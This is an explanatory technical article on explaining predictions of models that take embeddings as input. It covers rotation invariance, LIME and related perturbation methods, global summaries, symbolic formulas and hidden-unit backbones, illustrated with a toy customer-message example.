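# Explaining models that take embeddings as input, by the instances behind the embeddings

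## What needs explaining when a model's inputs are embeddings?

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, a sentence or a sound recording. It is computed by an encoder, a neural network that has learned from a large collection of examples to give similar lists to similar items. Programs for search, face recognition and topic sorting then use these lists instead of the originals. The lists are convenient for programmers because they all have the same length. But the individual numbers mean nothing to a person, which makes it hard to understand why a program did what it did.

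The chain starts with a raw instance, the photograph or sentence that a person can look at or read. The encoder turns it into an embedding. A second model, the head, makes the prediction from the embedding.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual text encoder, which cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers refines those vectors, and a last step pools them into one vector of fixed size by averaging them or taking the largest value in each dimension. To compare two texts, one multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the products, often dividing by the vectors' lengths to get the cosine similarity. In *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, Simhi and Markovitch (2022) used an encoder of this kind that outputs 768 numbers per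 text, and trained heads on those numbers to sort documents by topic. One head, a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees), classified 97.0% of BBC News articles correctly.

In *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) applied the same chain to faces. They ran press photographs of 12 well-known people through FaceNet, a face encoder from 2015, and trained a head to name the person from the embedding alone. The head was a neural network with five hidden layers of 80, 60, 40, 30 and 20 units, and its median accuracy was 60%.

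### Six messages in two dimensions

Hundreds of dimensions are hard to picture, so suppose a shop's encoder outputs only two numbers per customer message. The head sends a message to the billing team if the first number exceeds 2.5.

| | Message | Embedding | After a 90° rotation | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | My parcel never arrived | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | not billing |
| B | My order is late | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | not billing |
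| C | Where is my delivery? | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | not billing |
| D | I was charged twice | (5, 1) | (−1, 5) | billing |
| E | Refund my card | (5, 2) | (−2, 5) | billing |
| F | I was charged for a delivery that never came | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | billing |

### Local and global explanations

An explanation can cover one prediction or the whole model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines both exactly, generalising the scheme behind LIME, a method that explains one prediction by perturbing its input. Let f be the function that the opaque model computes on an input space X, and let T be a model from a class of simple candidates, also defined on X. The number L(T, f, A) measures how badly T reproduces f on a region A of X, and Ω(T) measures how complicated T is, for instance by counting its rules.

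T *approximates* f on A if its error there comes within a small tolerance of the lowest error that any candidate can reach. T *explains* f on A if, in addition, Ω(T) stays at or below a fixed limit κ. The two kinds of explanation then differ only in the region:

- A global explanation is an explanation on X_rel, the part of the input space on which people mean to use the model.
- A local explanation at a particular input x* is an explanation on the ball of radius r around x*, that is, on all inputs whose distance from x* is at most r.

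Message E is at (5, 2). With r = 2, every point in the ball around E has a first coordinate of at least 3, so the rule "always billing" is a flawless local explanation there. As a global explanation, it fails on half the messages. The definition of approximation is also relative, so if every candidate is poor, the least poor one passes. We therefore still need to know an explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces what the model does. Fossemò and colleagues estimate fidelity by comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's on a sample.

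These definitions work well when X consists of things people understand. The networks that Fossemò and colleagues explained ranked recipes, so a simple T could be a short list of rules about ingredients. When the model is a head, X is the embedding space. The best candidate for the toy head is "billing if the first coordinate exceeds 2.5", which has perfect fidelity and about the lowest complexity a rule can have. By the definition it is an excellent global explanation, but the shop's staff would learn nothing from it. Livanos and Davidson warn that explanations in terms of the input "may be useless" for embeddings.

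Naming the coordinates helps only if the names are right. Simhi and Markovitch imagine an algorithm that assigns a random English word to each dimension. A classifier trained on the renamed features agrees with the original 100% of the time, and every feature is a readable word. Our rule might become "billing if *marmalade* exceeds 2.5". An explanation can therefore have perfect agreement and readable vocabulary without conveying anything about the embedding.

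### Rotating the coordinates

*Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* (Davidson, Livanos and colleagues, 2022) calls the dimensions of embedding spaces "completely meaningless to a human". No one has labelled these dimensions, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect this.

Rotating all six points by 90 degrees about the origin sends (x, y) to (−y, x), as the fourth column of the table shows. Every message except A, which sits at the origin, gets new coordinates. If the head's rule changes to "billing if the *second* coordinate exceeds 2.5", D, E and F still go to billing and A, B and C still do not. The original system uses only the first coordinate and the rotated system uses only the second, yet they route every message the same way. A rotation of 45 degrees, with the rule changed to match, would give both coordinates equal weight.

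Rotating or reflecting the embedding leaves a linear head's score unchanged if the head's weights are transformed the same way. The score is wᵀu, where u is the embedding and w is the vector of weights, which is (1, 0) in the toy example. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or a reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Replacing u with Qᵀu and w with Qᵀw gives the score (Qᵀw)ᵀ(Qᵀu) = wᵀQQᵀu = wᵀu. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves this result for linear models on embeddings of categorical variables and concludes that interpretation should concern structural relationships rather than specific coordinate values.

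A neural network head changes little, since its first layer also computes weighted sums and can absorb the rotation in its weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) makes the same argument for word embeddings with any invertible matrix M. Applying M to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow gives a model with the same outputs but entirely different embedding axes. A nearest-neighbour head needs no adjustment after a rotation because it uses only distances. Decision trees, however, compare one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so after a 45-degree rotation a tree would need many splits to approximate one slanted boundary. For a random forest like Simhi and Markovitch's, the choice of axes therefore affects what the head can easily learn, but this doesn't give the axes any meaning for a reader.

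As long as this system's encoder stays fixed, the first coordinate does determine the output. But training the encoder again may well rotate the space. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that repeated runs of the same technique on the same texts give spaces with random orientations, and Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, found that a retrained model generally differs from the first by an almost orthogonal transformation. A label that someone had worked out for coordinate 17 would then no longer apply.

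### What a rotation leaves alone

The rotation preserves distances and angles, so each point keeps the same neighbours. F lies exactly 2 away from both C and D before and after the rotation. The rotation also preserves the list of which message produced which point, and a person can use that list to understand the model. "The head sends D, E and F to billing, and of these F lies closest to the delivery messages" remains true after any rotation, and a shop manager can check it by reading six sentences. Anchoring means giving a point, region or direction its meaning by showing the raw instances found there. The simplest anchor is an exemplar, a real instance chosen to stand for those near it.

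Distances have their own weakness, since the head's predictions do not determine them. If we multiply each message's second coordinate in the original table by 10 and keep the original rule, no prediction changes, but C ("Where is my delivery?"), whose nearest neighbour was B ("My order is late"), is now closest to F, a billing message. Papageorgiou notes that invertible maps need not preserve the geometry, and *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) shows that solutions that fit the training objective equally well can differ in their distances.

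So an explanation built on neighbours is only as good as the encoder is at placing similar instances close together. There is evidence that FaceNet does this well. Livanos and Davidson report that its developers designed it to place photographs of the same person close together, and showed that photographs of one face under different angles and lighting have closer embeddings than photographs of two faces under the same angle and lighting.

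### Axes that are better than random

The rotation argument proves that coordinates can be arbitrary, and in practice training seems to leave them mostly arbitrary.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, on hidden layers of 12 language models. For each unit of one model, they found the single axis of another model that tracked it best on some sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. Averaged over pairs of models, the correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs. The original axes also did better at matching readable features such as grammatical correctness and people's ratings of how strongly a word evokes each sense. The gap was close to zero in untrained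 networks and grew during training. But the best rotation the researchers found beat the original axes by a wide margin on these features, so most of what a reader would want to find does not lie along single axes. These were general language models, and the effect could be larger or smaller in encoders built to output one embedding per sentence.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that networks trained from different random starting weights line up better along their own axes than along rotated ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the neurons of two trained networks match each other less well than those of two untrained ones, for all but the narrowest networks. Both results can hold because the first paper compares against a rotated copy of the same network and the second against networks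 with random weights. The second paper also gives evidence against fully arbitrary axes. After a random rotation of a hidden layer in an image classifier with 92% accuracy, retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly.

Architecture partly explains this. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately encourages features to line up with the units, though *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that they often don't. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) found alignment with the directions that the activation function singles out, rather than with the standard axes as such.

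One can also look for better axes. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a method that rotates word embeddings until each row or column of the embedding table has only a few large values. In a test of the new axes, human annotators saw the top five words of an axis plus an intruder and had to spot the intruder. Even with these axes, a person still needs the top words to understand what an axis is about.

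### Encoder, head and arrangement

Someone who asks why F went to billing may want to know what in the sentence made the encoder place it at (3, 1). An answer has to refer to the words. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) answer the equivalent question for images, without a head. They treat each number in the embedding as a separate output, compute which parts of the image influence it, and merge the resulting maps into one, because hundreds of maps are too many to inspect. Why two texts have similar embeddings is also a question about the encoder. Opitz and colleagues point out that it calls for special methods, because a similarity depends on how two inputs interact and cannot be attributed to the features of either one alone.

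The question may instead be where the head draws its decision boundary. The embeddings are then taken as given, and each dimension, as Bertolini and colleagues put it, acts simply as an input feature. If the threshold moves from 2.5 to 3.5, F no longer goes to billing, although the encoder and all six points are unchanged. For a global explanation of a head, X_rel is the set of embeddings that real messages produce, which may be a small part of the embedding space.

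The arrangement of the data also needs explaining, separately from the encoder and the head. A, B and C form one group, D and E form another, and F sits in between, and they were arranged this way before anyone trained a head. Adding a thousand new messages about forgotten passwords would change the arrangement but leave the encoder and the head unchanged. Davidson and colleagues clustered embeddings of the sentences in the first Harry Potter novel and of photographs of three politicians, and wanted to explain the whole clustering. They argue that explanation is most needed in clustering because there are no labels to build it around.

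Confusing the encoder's errors with the head's can lead to repairing the wrong part. Suppose the encoder had put F at (1, 2), among the delivery messages. The head would apply the same rule and withhold the message from the billing team, and even a perfect explanation of the head would reveal no fault in it. The face-naming system's 60% accuracy raises the same problem on real data. The encoder may have placed a misnamed photograph among another person's photographs, or the head may have drawn its boundary badly. The dataset held only 53 images of each of the least-photographed people, so it is reasonable to suspect the head, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure alone.

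## Can LIME and other perturbation methods explain a model that takes embeddings?

LIME can explain a prediction that a model makes from an embedding, but the explanation is only as readable as the parts of the input that LIME varies. A person can follow an explanation in words or image patches, but not one in embedding coordinates. LIME only needs to query the model many times, without access to its inner workings, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) credits much of the method's popularity to this.

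### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separate the form of an instance that the model uses from the form that a person reads. The model's form, x, is a list of d numbers. The readable form, x′, is a list of d′ zeros and ones. For a text, each entry of x′ records whether a certain word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar neighbouring pixels is visible or greyed out. LIME explains the prediction for x in four steps:

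1. It switches off a random selection of the ones in x′, which gives a perturbed version z′. It repeats this N times, with N in the thousands.
2. It turns each z′ back into an input z that the model accepts, and records the model's output f(z).
3. It gives each z a weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean for images) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x.
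4. It fits a linear model g(z′) = w·z′ to the recorded outputs, allowing at most K non-zero weights in w. These weights are the explanation.

The objective behind these steps is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ], with L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here ξ(x) is the explanation, G is the class of candidate models, and L is the sum of squared differences between the model and a candidate g over all perturbed versions of x, with versions closer to x weighted more heavily. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words would take too long, so LIME chooses K words with Lasso, a regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. This is a local explanation in the sense defined earlier, with a gradual weighting in place of the ball of radius r and K in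 place of the complexity limit κ.

The objective does not specify what the entries of x′ represent. With a model that takes embeddings, one can vary the coordinates of the embedding, the words or patches of the raw instance, or the activations in a hidden layer, using a decoder to turn the varied activations back into raw instances.

### Varying the coordinates

The easiest option is to treat the embedding as a row of tabular data. For tabular data, LIME takes statistics of each feature from the training set and uses them to generate perturbed rows (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021, *LIONETS*). This needs neither the raw instance nor the encoder, and querying a small head takes little compute.

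For the shop's message E, "Refund my card", LIME would give all the weight to the first coordinate and none to the second. That is correct, but the staff would learn no more from it than from the head's rule. With 768 coordinates and K = 6, the reader would get six coordinate numbers and their weights.

Varying each coordinate separately also produces unrealistic vectors, because it ignores the correlations between coordinates in real embeddings. For example, some encoders output only vectors of length one, and adding independent noise almost always changes the length, giving a vector the encoder can never output. The head was not trained on vectors like these, so its output on them may have little to do with its behaviour on real messages. The perturbed vectors have no messages behind them that anyone could look up.

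### Varying the words or patches

Ribeiro and colleagues propose explaining models that take word embeddings through the presence or absence of words, because people can't understand the embeddings themselves. A companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), describes being able to use different features in the explanation than in the model as a main advantage of treating the model as a black box. LIME deletes some words, the encoder embeds what is left, and the head scores the new embedding.

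Take message F, "I was charged for a delivery that never came", and split it into two phrases. The head's score is the first coordinate. Suppose the encoder gives these results:

| Text that remains | Head's score |
|---|---|
| Both phrases | 3 |
| "I was charged" | 5 |
| "for a delivery that never came" | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 1 |

If we weight the four versions equally and allow a constant term, the best linear fit gives "I was charged" a weight of 3.25 and the delivery phrase a weight of −1.25. A shop manager can see from these weights that mentioning the charge moves the message towards billing and mentioning the delivery moves it away. Rotating the embedding space and adjusting the head to match changes none of the four scores, so the explanation stays the same. The fit is approximate, predicting 3.375 for the full message instead of 3.

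SHAP, a related method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among the features. It adds the features one at a time and credits each with its average contribution over all possible orders. In this example the two orders give the same 3.25 and −1.25, which add up to 2, the difference between the full message's score and the empty one's. More features mean far more combinations to consider, and Mollas and colleagues list the heavy computation as SHAP's drawback. Like LIME, SHAP requires a choice between coordinates and words as the features.

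Some evidence suggests that word and patch explanations work on models that take embeddings. Ribeiro and colleagues trained random forests of 1,000 trees on the average word embedding of each product review. They then labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy and tested whether simulated users could tell from an explanation which predictions depended on those features. LIME did better than three other methods on these forests and on every other model tested.

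Their best-known experiment also used a head on top of an encoder. They trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies using activations from an early layer of Inception, an image network. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow, and the head learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw LIME's patches for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs a second time, but the patches exposed a fault that nobody could have found in the activation values.

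The stricter tests of LIME did not involve embeddings. In one test where the important features were known, LIME recovered over 90% of them, but the models were a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree that took word counts as input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* proves that for a linear model, LIME's weight for a word is approximately the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value, which is a word count adjusted for how common the word is. Such a model has a separate input for each word, whereas an encoder mixes the words, so a weight for each word can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a network that takes sentence embeddings and rates "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination made the rating positive. Someone reading the weights might conclude that "bad" makes a rating more positive on its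 own.

Perturbing image patches can also miss the reason for a prediction. For example, if a model labels photographs as retro because they are sepia-toned, no choice of visible patches can reveal this, because every patch is sepia.

### When is an explanation in terms of the input useless?

If someone still has the raw instance and can run the encoder, a perturbation method can explain the model's prediction in terms of that instance, as the snow experiment shows. Livanos and Davidson's warning that explanations in terms of the input may be useless for embeddings is too strong in this case, though it is right if "the input" means the embedding's coordinates.

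The warning does hold when only the vectors remain. If a company has deleted its customers' photographs for privacy and kept the face embeddings, there is nothing to mask. The warning also holds when people cannot read the raw instances. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) lists Spec2Vec, which represents mass spectra, among the uses of embeddings. A chemist may learn something from a highlighted peak, but most people would not.

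Even when the original inputs and the encoder are available, LIME's weights cannot show whether the encoder or the head caused the error when a message goes to the wrong team. LIME deletes words from the message and runs the result through the encoder and then the head, so its weights describe the two as one function.

### Broken sentences and unstable weights

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes generating the nearby versions of an input as a major complication of LIME. Deleting random words produces texts that nobody would write. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on embeddings in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages with BERT, a widely used language encoder, then removed either one random sentence from each passage or the same number of random words. They compared the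 resulting clouds of embeddings with the original cloud using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences. In a second test, a random forest using the embeddings was far better at recognising passages with five words missing than passages with a sentence missing.

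This matters for a head because its inputs are these shifted embeddings. LIME fits its weights to the head's outputs on them, and the head may not have been trained on anything similar.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible words. Anchors, which explains a prediction by a short rule about which words are present, can use BERT to do this. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that using BERT makes Anchors 10 times slower, even on small documents, without significantly improving the explanations.

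Another remedy is to remove whole sentences instead of single words, which also leaves far fewer combinations to try. The passages that Rychener and colleagues used averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways of deleting words but only about 34 ways of deleting sentences. Twenty samples cover more than half of the sentence deletions. On a benchmark where the task is to find the sentence that contains the answer to a question, their sentence-based method scored 88.6 out of 100 for overlap with the right sentence, using ten samples per text. LIME scored 37.7 with ten samples and 58.0 with a hundred. The gap is large, although the benchmark counts whole sentences, which suits their method.

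Too few samples also make LIME's weights unstable, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, using a network that predicts attributes such as tumour site and tissue type from the word embeddings of cancer pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long. At LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations, the explanation of a single report changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they estimated that repeatable explanations need close to 50,000 perturbations. That raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, or roughly 80 hours for 1,000 reports.

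The figure of 50,000 applies to long documents. A six-word message has only 2⁶ = 64 versions, as Mollas and colleagues point out, and LIME can try them all. But repeatable weights can still be wrong, because 50,000 broken texts will produce the same misleading weights every time.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues switched to a gradient method. For each occurrence of a word, it computes the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in the word's embedding. It then subtracts the average of all word embeddings from the word's embedding and takes the dot product of the result with the gradient. This gives each occurrence one number, which does not change if the word embeddings are rotated. The method took one or two seconds per report, and its results compared well with LIME's. Unlike LIME, it requires access to the network's internals.

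### Varying a hidden layer and decoding

Two inputs that look different can have nearly the same activations, and two that look alike can have different ones. Mollas and colleagues give an example from a toy network with six inputs and four units in the penultimate layer, just before the output. LIME produced a neighbour at a distance of 0.38 from the original input, but the two were almost identical in the penultimate layer. Their method, LioNets, therefore generates the neighbours in that layer.

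LioNets starts from the instance's activations and makes three copies for each unit, adding weak, medium or strong random noise to that unit alone and keeping its value within the range observed in training. If that gives too few neighbours, it adds copies with weak noise on several units at once. A decoder, trained to reconstruct raw inputs from activations, turns each copy back into a text. The network makes predictions for these texts, and LioNets fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to neighbours that were closer to the instance in the hidden layer. Decoded texts can contain words that the original lacked, so the explanation can also list words that would have changed the prediction if added.

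The decoder is the weak point. Mollas and colleagues found it easy to train on TF-IDF values, but training it on word embeddings took a lot of experimentation. Their results on embeddings were also mixed. On 996 online comments, some of which contained hate speech, the average error of LioNets' linear model on held-out data was 0.002, against 0.026 for LIME. They counted a weight as untruthful if changing the word did not move the output as the weight implied, and 48.5% of LioNets' weights were untruthful, against 46.3% of LIME's. LioNets' weights also changed about twice as much as LIME's when the least important word was deleted. So LioNets' linear model imitated the network more closely on its own neighbours, but its word weights were no more reliable.

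For a separate head, one could perturb the embedding, query the head directly and use the decoder only to describe each perturbed vector in words. This might even explain a stored embedding whose text no longer exists. But the words would be the decoder's guess at what the vector means, so any error in the guess would carry over into the explanation.

### From many local explanations to a global one

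LIME explains one prediction at a time. Its global variant, SP-LIME, shows a user a small number B of predictions with their explanations. It first runs LIME on all n available instances and puts the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each instance and a column for each word. The importance of word j is I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij), so a word that matters in many texts scores highly. SP-LIME then looks for the B instances whose explanations together contain words with the largest total importance. Finding the best set exactly is too hard, so it adds one instance at a time, always the one that increases this total most. This method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

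In a test on Mechanical Turk, people without expertise in machine learning compared two classifiers that separate texts on Christianity from texts on atheism. One had learned from email headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, while the cleaned-up version scored 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, it scored only 57.3%, compared with 69.0% for the cleaned-up version. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would therefore have picked the classifier that generalized worse. After viewing six explanations for each classifier, most people picked the better one, and they did considerably better when SP-LIME chose the instances than when the instances were chosen at random.

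The people in this test saw real texts, so SP-LIME resembles the exemplar methods. But it chooses texts that contain important words the others lack, and such texts need not be typical of their neighbours in embedding space. It also needs each column to mean the same thing in every row. This holds for a word such as "refund", but not for image patches, because the third patch of one photograph has nothing to do with the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to images.

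SP-LIME does not show how many predictions each explanation represents. To fill this gap, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) proposes GAM, which groups similar explanations. GAM takes the absolute value of each weight, rescales each explanation so that its weights add up to one, and compares explanations by how they rank the features. Disagreement about the order of two heavily weighted features counts most. GAM then sorts the explanations into K groups, each represented by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest.

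Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which feature A determined the class of half the instances and feature B determined the class of the other half. GAM used LIME's weights to split the instances into groups of 953 and 1,047. Feature A had 93% of the weight in the first group's medoid, and feature B had 95% in the second's.

GAM discards the sign of each weight, so two messages for which "delivery" mattered equally could land in the same group even if the word pulled one towards billing and pushed the other away. GAM also assumes that every feature appears in every explanation, but with short messages, most words would be missing from most explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues restrict GAM to features with a well-defined meaning. It would run on embedding coordinates, but it would return rankings of dimensions that nobody can interpret.

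Dhaubhadel and colleagues handled sparse texts differently and on a much larger scale. They computed gradient explanations for about 13,000 reports, added up each word's weights within a report, and put the sums in a table with a row for each report and a column for each word. They then reduced the table to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most. Lung cancer reports formed one ray for each tissue type. Reports with evidence for two types, such as both "squamous" and "small", lay beside the rays. Some wrongly classified reports lay on a ray, which suggested that their labels were wrong. The map helped the researchers sort errors by likely cause, but they have not yet shown that acting on it improves the classifier. Adding up a word's weights also discards the context of each occurrence, which the local explanations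 kept.

None of these summaries is a global explanation in the strict sense given earlier. A user who has read explanations of six messages still has to guess how the head will treat a seventh, and the same word may push the prediction in opposite directions in different messages. We can measure each local model's fidelity near its own instance, but there is no single model whose error we could measure over all messages.

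### Explaining the distance between two embeddings

When there is no head, Meijer and Bos's Distance Explainer can be used to explain why two instances lie close together. It keeps one instance fixed as the reference and covers the other, always an image in their tests, with random masks that each hide about half of it. The encoder embeds each masked version, and the program records its cosine distance to the reference.

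Meijer and Bos tried averaging the masks, weighted by distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so the weights were almost equal. Instead, they rank the masks by distance, add up the 10% that left the image closest to the reference, and subtract the 10% that left it farthest away. The resulting map shows which regions bring the image closer to the reference and which move it farther away. When a photograph of a bee was compared with one of a fly, the wings brought the two closer and the bee's stripes moved them farther apart.

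The reference can be just a stored embedding, because the method never changes it. The other item in the pair must be available in raw form, and the encoder is needed to embed its masked versions.

Meijer and Bos measured how much the maps vary between runs with different random masks. The standard deviation per pixel for the bee and the fly was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000. Halving the noise therefore takes about four times as many masks, and each mask requires one run of the encoder. They use 1,000 masks by default.

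Even with more masks, the map depends on how much of the image each mask leaves visible, which the user has to choose. When a photograph of a car was compared with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels if each mask left about a tenth of the image visible, and the body of the car if it left more. Both maps are plausible, because a wheel on its own could belong to a bicycle. The tests covered a handful of images, and for the image pairs the "embeddings" were the 1,000 class probabilities of an image classifier, whose dimensions have names, unlike those of most embeddings. Each map explains only one pair, so explaining the layout of a whole collection would take a very large number of maps.

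### A global formula in unreadable coordinates

A formula can also describe the head's task globally, without referring to the raw instances. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) found such formulas with genetic programming, which keeps and recombines the best-performing arithmetic expressions over many generations. They took embeddings from fixed encoders and evolved a formula for each class from the coordinates, constants and the four basic operations. The predicted class is the one whose formula gives the highest value. They ran this 30 times per dataset and kept the simplest result that performed within one standard error of the best.

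For handwritten digits, the formulas together use 17 of the 1,024 coordinates and reach an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.991. This is the one for the first class, where d618 is coordinate 618:

d618 + d303 − (d12 × d901) / (d618 + d303 − 1.73)

The formula is short, exact and valid for every possible input, unlike any collection of LIME explanations. Other tasks need much more complex formulas. By the researchers' own complexity count, the formulas for digits score 867 and those for ten kinds of everyday object score 45,331. On a set of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, the F1 score was only 0.81.

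Khorshidi and colleagues call their formulas surrogates, but they fitted the formulas to the correct labels rather than to an existing head's outputs, so each formula is itself a head. The scores show that arithmetic on a few coordinates can do the task, but they don't show that any other head works this way. To explain the shop's head, we would have to fit a formula to that head's outputs and report how often the two agree.

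Even perfect agreement would not explain what the coordinates represent. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas explain decisions in the embedding space, and that another method is needed to trace an influential coordinate back to words or image regions. They found that coordinates 687 and 112 of the same text encoder matter most for both the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of newsgroup posts, but this does not show what either coordinate represents.

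Readers cannot check such a formula against what they know, either. One of the printed newsgroup formulas contains coordinate 831, although the embedding has only 768 coordinates. Readers can spot this mistake because the number is too large, but they could not have spotted a mistaken 381 by reading the formula.

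## What do explanations built from hidden-unit activations show?

When the head is a neural network, we can explain it using its hidden units instead of the embedding's coordinates. Each instance activates some units strongly and others weakly or not at all, so we can describe the head by the units that a group of instances activates together.

Suppose the shop replaces its threshold with a small network that has two hidden units and makes the same decisions. With x as the first coordinate of the embedding, unit 1 outputs max(0, x − 1) and unit 2 outputs max(0, 4 − x). Both are ReLUs, which output a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant if that total is positive, and zero otherwise. The score is unit 1 minus unit 2, and messages with a positive score go to billing.

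| | Message | x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | My parcel never arrived | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| B | My order is late | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| C | Where is my delivery? | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| D | I was charged twice | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E | Refund my card | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| F | I was charged for a delivery that never came | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to charges and refunds, unit 2 responds to deliveries, and message F activates both. If we rotate the embeddings and adjust the first layer's weights to compensate, the coordinates change but the units' values stay the same. However, we know what unit 1 responds to only because the table lists the messages next to it. We couldn't tell from the formula max(0, x − 1) alone.

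### Backbones

Livanos and Davidson use the term *backbone* for the hidden units that a group of instances activates together. The group can be any set of instances that needs explaining, such as the photographs of one politician that a network classified correctly, or the ones it misclassified.

For each instance and each hidden unit, they compute an influence score:

influence = |activation| × (sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights)

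So a unit needs both a strong activation and strong connections to score highly. If the sum runs over the outgoing weights, the score also doesn't depend on the unit's scale, which is arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and its constant doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights then restores both the network's output and the influence score. But because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the unit pushed the prediction towards a class or away from it.

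Livanos and Davidson then make a table with a row for each instance and a column for each hidden unit. In each row, they enter 1 for the r most influential units and 0 for the rest, choosing r to suit the application. With r = 1, the shop's billing messages D, E and F each have a 1 under unit 1, and the other three messages each have a 1 under unit 2.

An ideal set of backbones, one for each group, meets four requirements:

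- **Coverage:** every instance in the group activates every unit in its backbone.
- **Distinctness:** no two backbones share a unit.
- **Connectedness:** each backbone has at least one unit in every hidden layer, and non-zero weights link its units.
- **Small size:** the backbones contain as few units as possible.

In the toy network, unit 1 for billing and unit 2 for everything else meet all four. Larger networks rarely have such a neat explanation. Livanos and Davidson give an example with five instances and eight units, in which four units are each active for four instances and the other four are each active for only one. No unit is active for all five instances, so the intersection of their active units is empty, while the union contains all eight units. Neither operation picks out the four common units, which are clearly the best summary.

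### Finding a backbone by pattern mining

Livanos and Davidson write the four requirements as an integer linear program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values, and prove that solving it is intractable. Often no solution exists. They can relax the problem by letting a backbone miss some instances and share some units, but even the relaxed version takes a lot of computation to solve.

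They therefore use a heuristic from pattern mining, a field that studies questions such as which products customers often buy together. Here each instance is a shopping basket and the units it activates are the products. The heuristic has two stages:

1. It looks for a connected set of units, with at least one in every layer, that all instances in the group activate. If there is none, it lowers the requirement by one instance and searches again, until it finds one.
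2. It adds the next most frequent pattern of units, and continues until an addition would lower the F-score. Precision here is the share of the backbone's units that an instance activates, and recall is the share of the instance's active units that the backbone contains.

The first stage alone would miss patterns that are almost as common as the one it selects. In the second stage, adding units raises recall, but adding rare ones lowers precision. Livanos and Davidson prove that the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other solution does better on coverage, distinctness or size without doing worse on another of the three. The theorem doesn't determine which compromise the heuristic will reach, and the compromises were very different on their two non-image datasets.

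The first dataset consists of sound recordings. Bulbul, the network that won a 2018 bird detection challenge, predicts from a recording's spectrogram whether the recording contains a bird. Livanos and Davidson retrained it and looked for backbones in its two fully connected hidden layers, which have 256 and 32 units. The first pattern covered 80% of the instances, and 14 more raised this to nearly 100%, with only 3% overlap between backbones. This took 12 minutes on average. The relaxed integer program ran for 24 hours and reached 60% coverage with 30% overlap.

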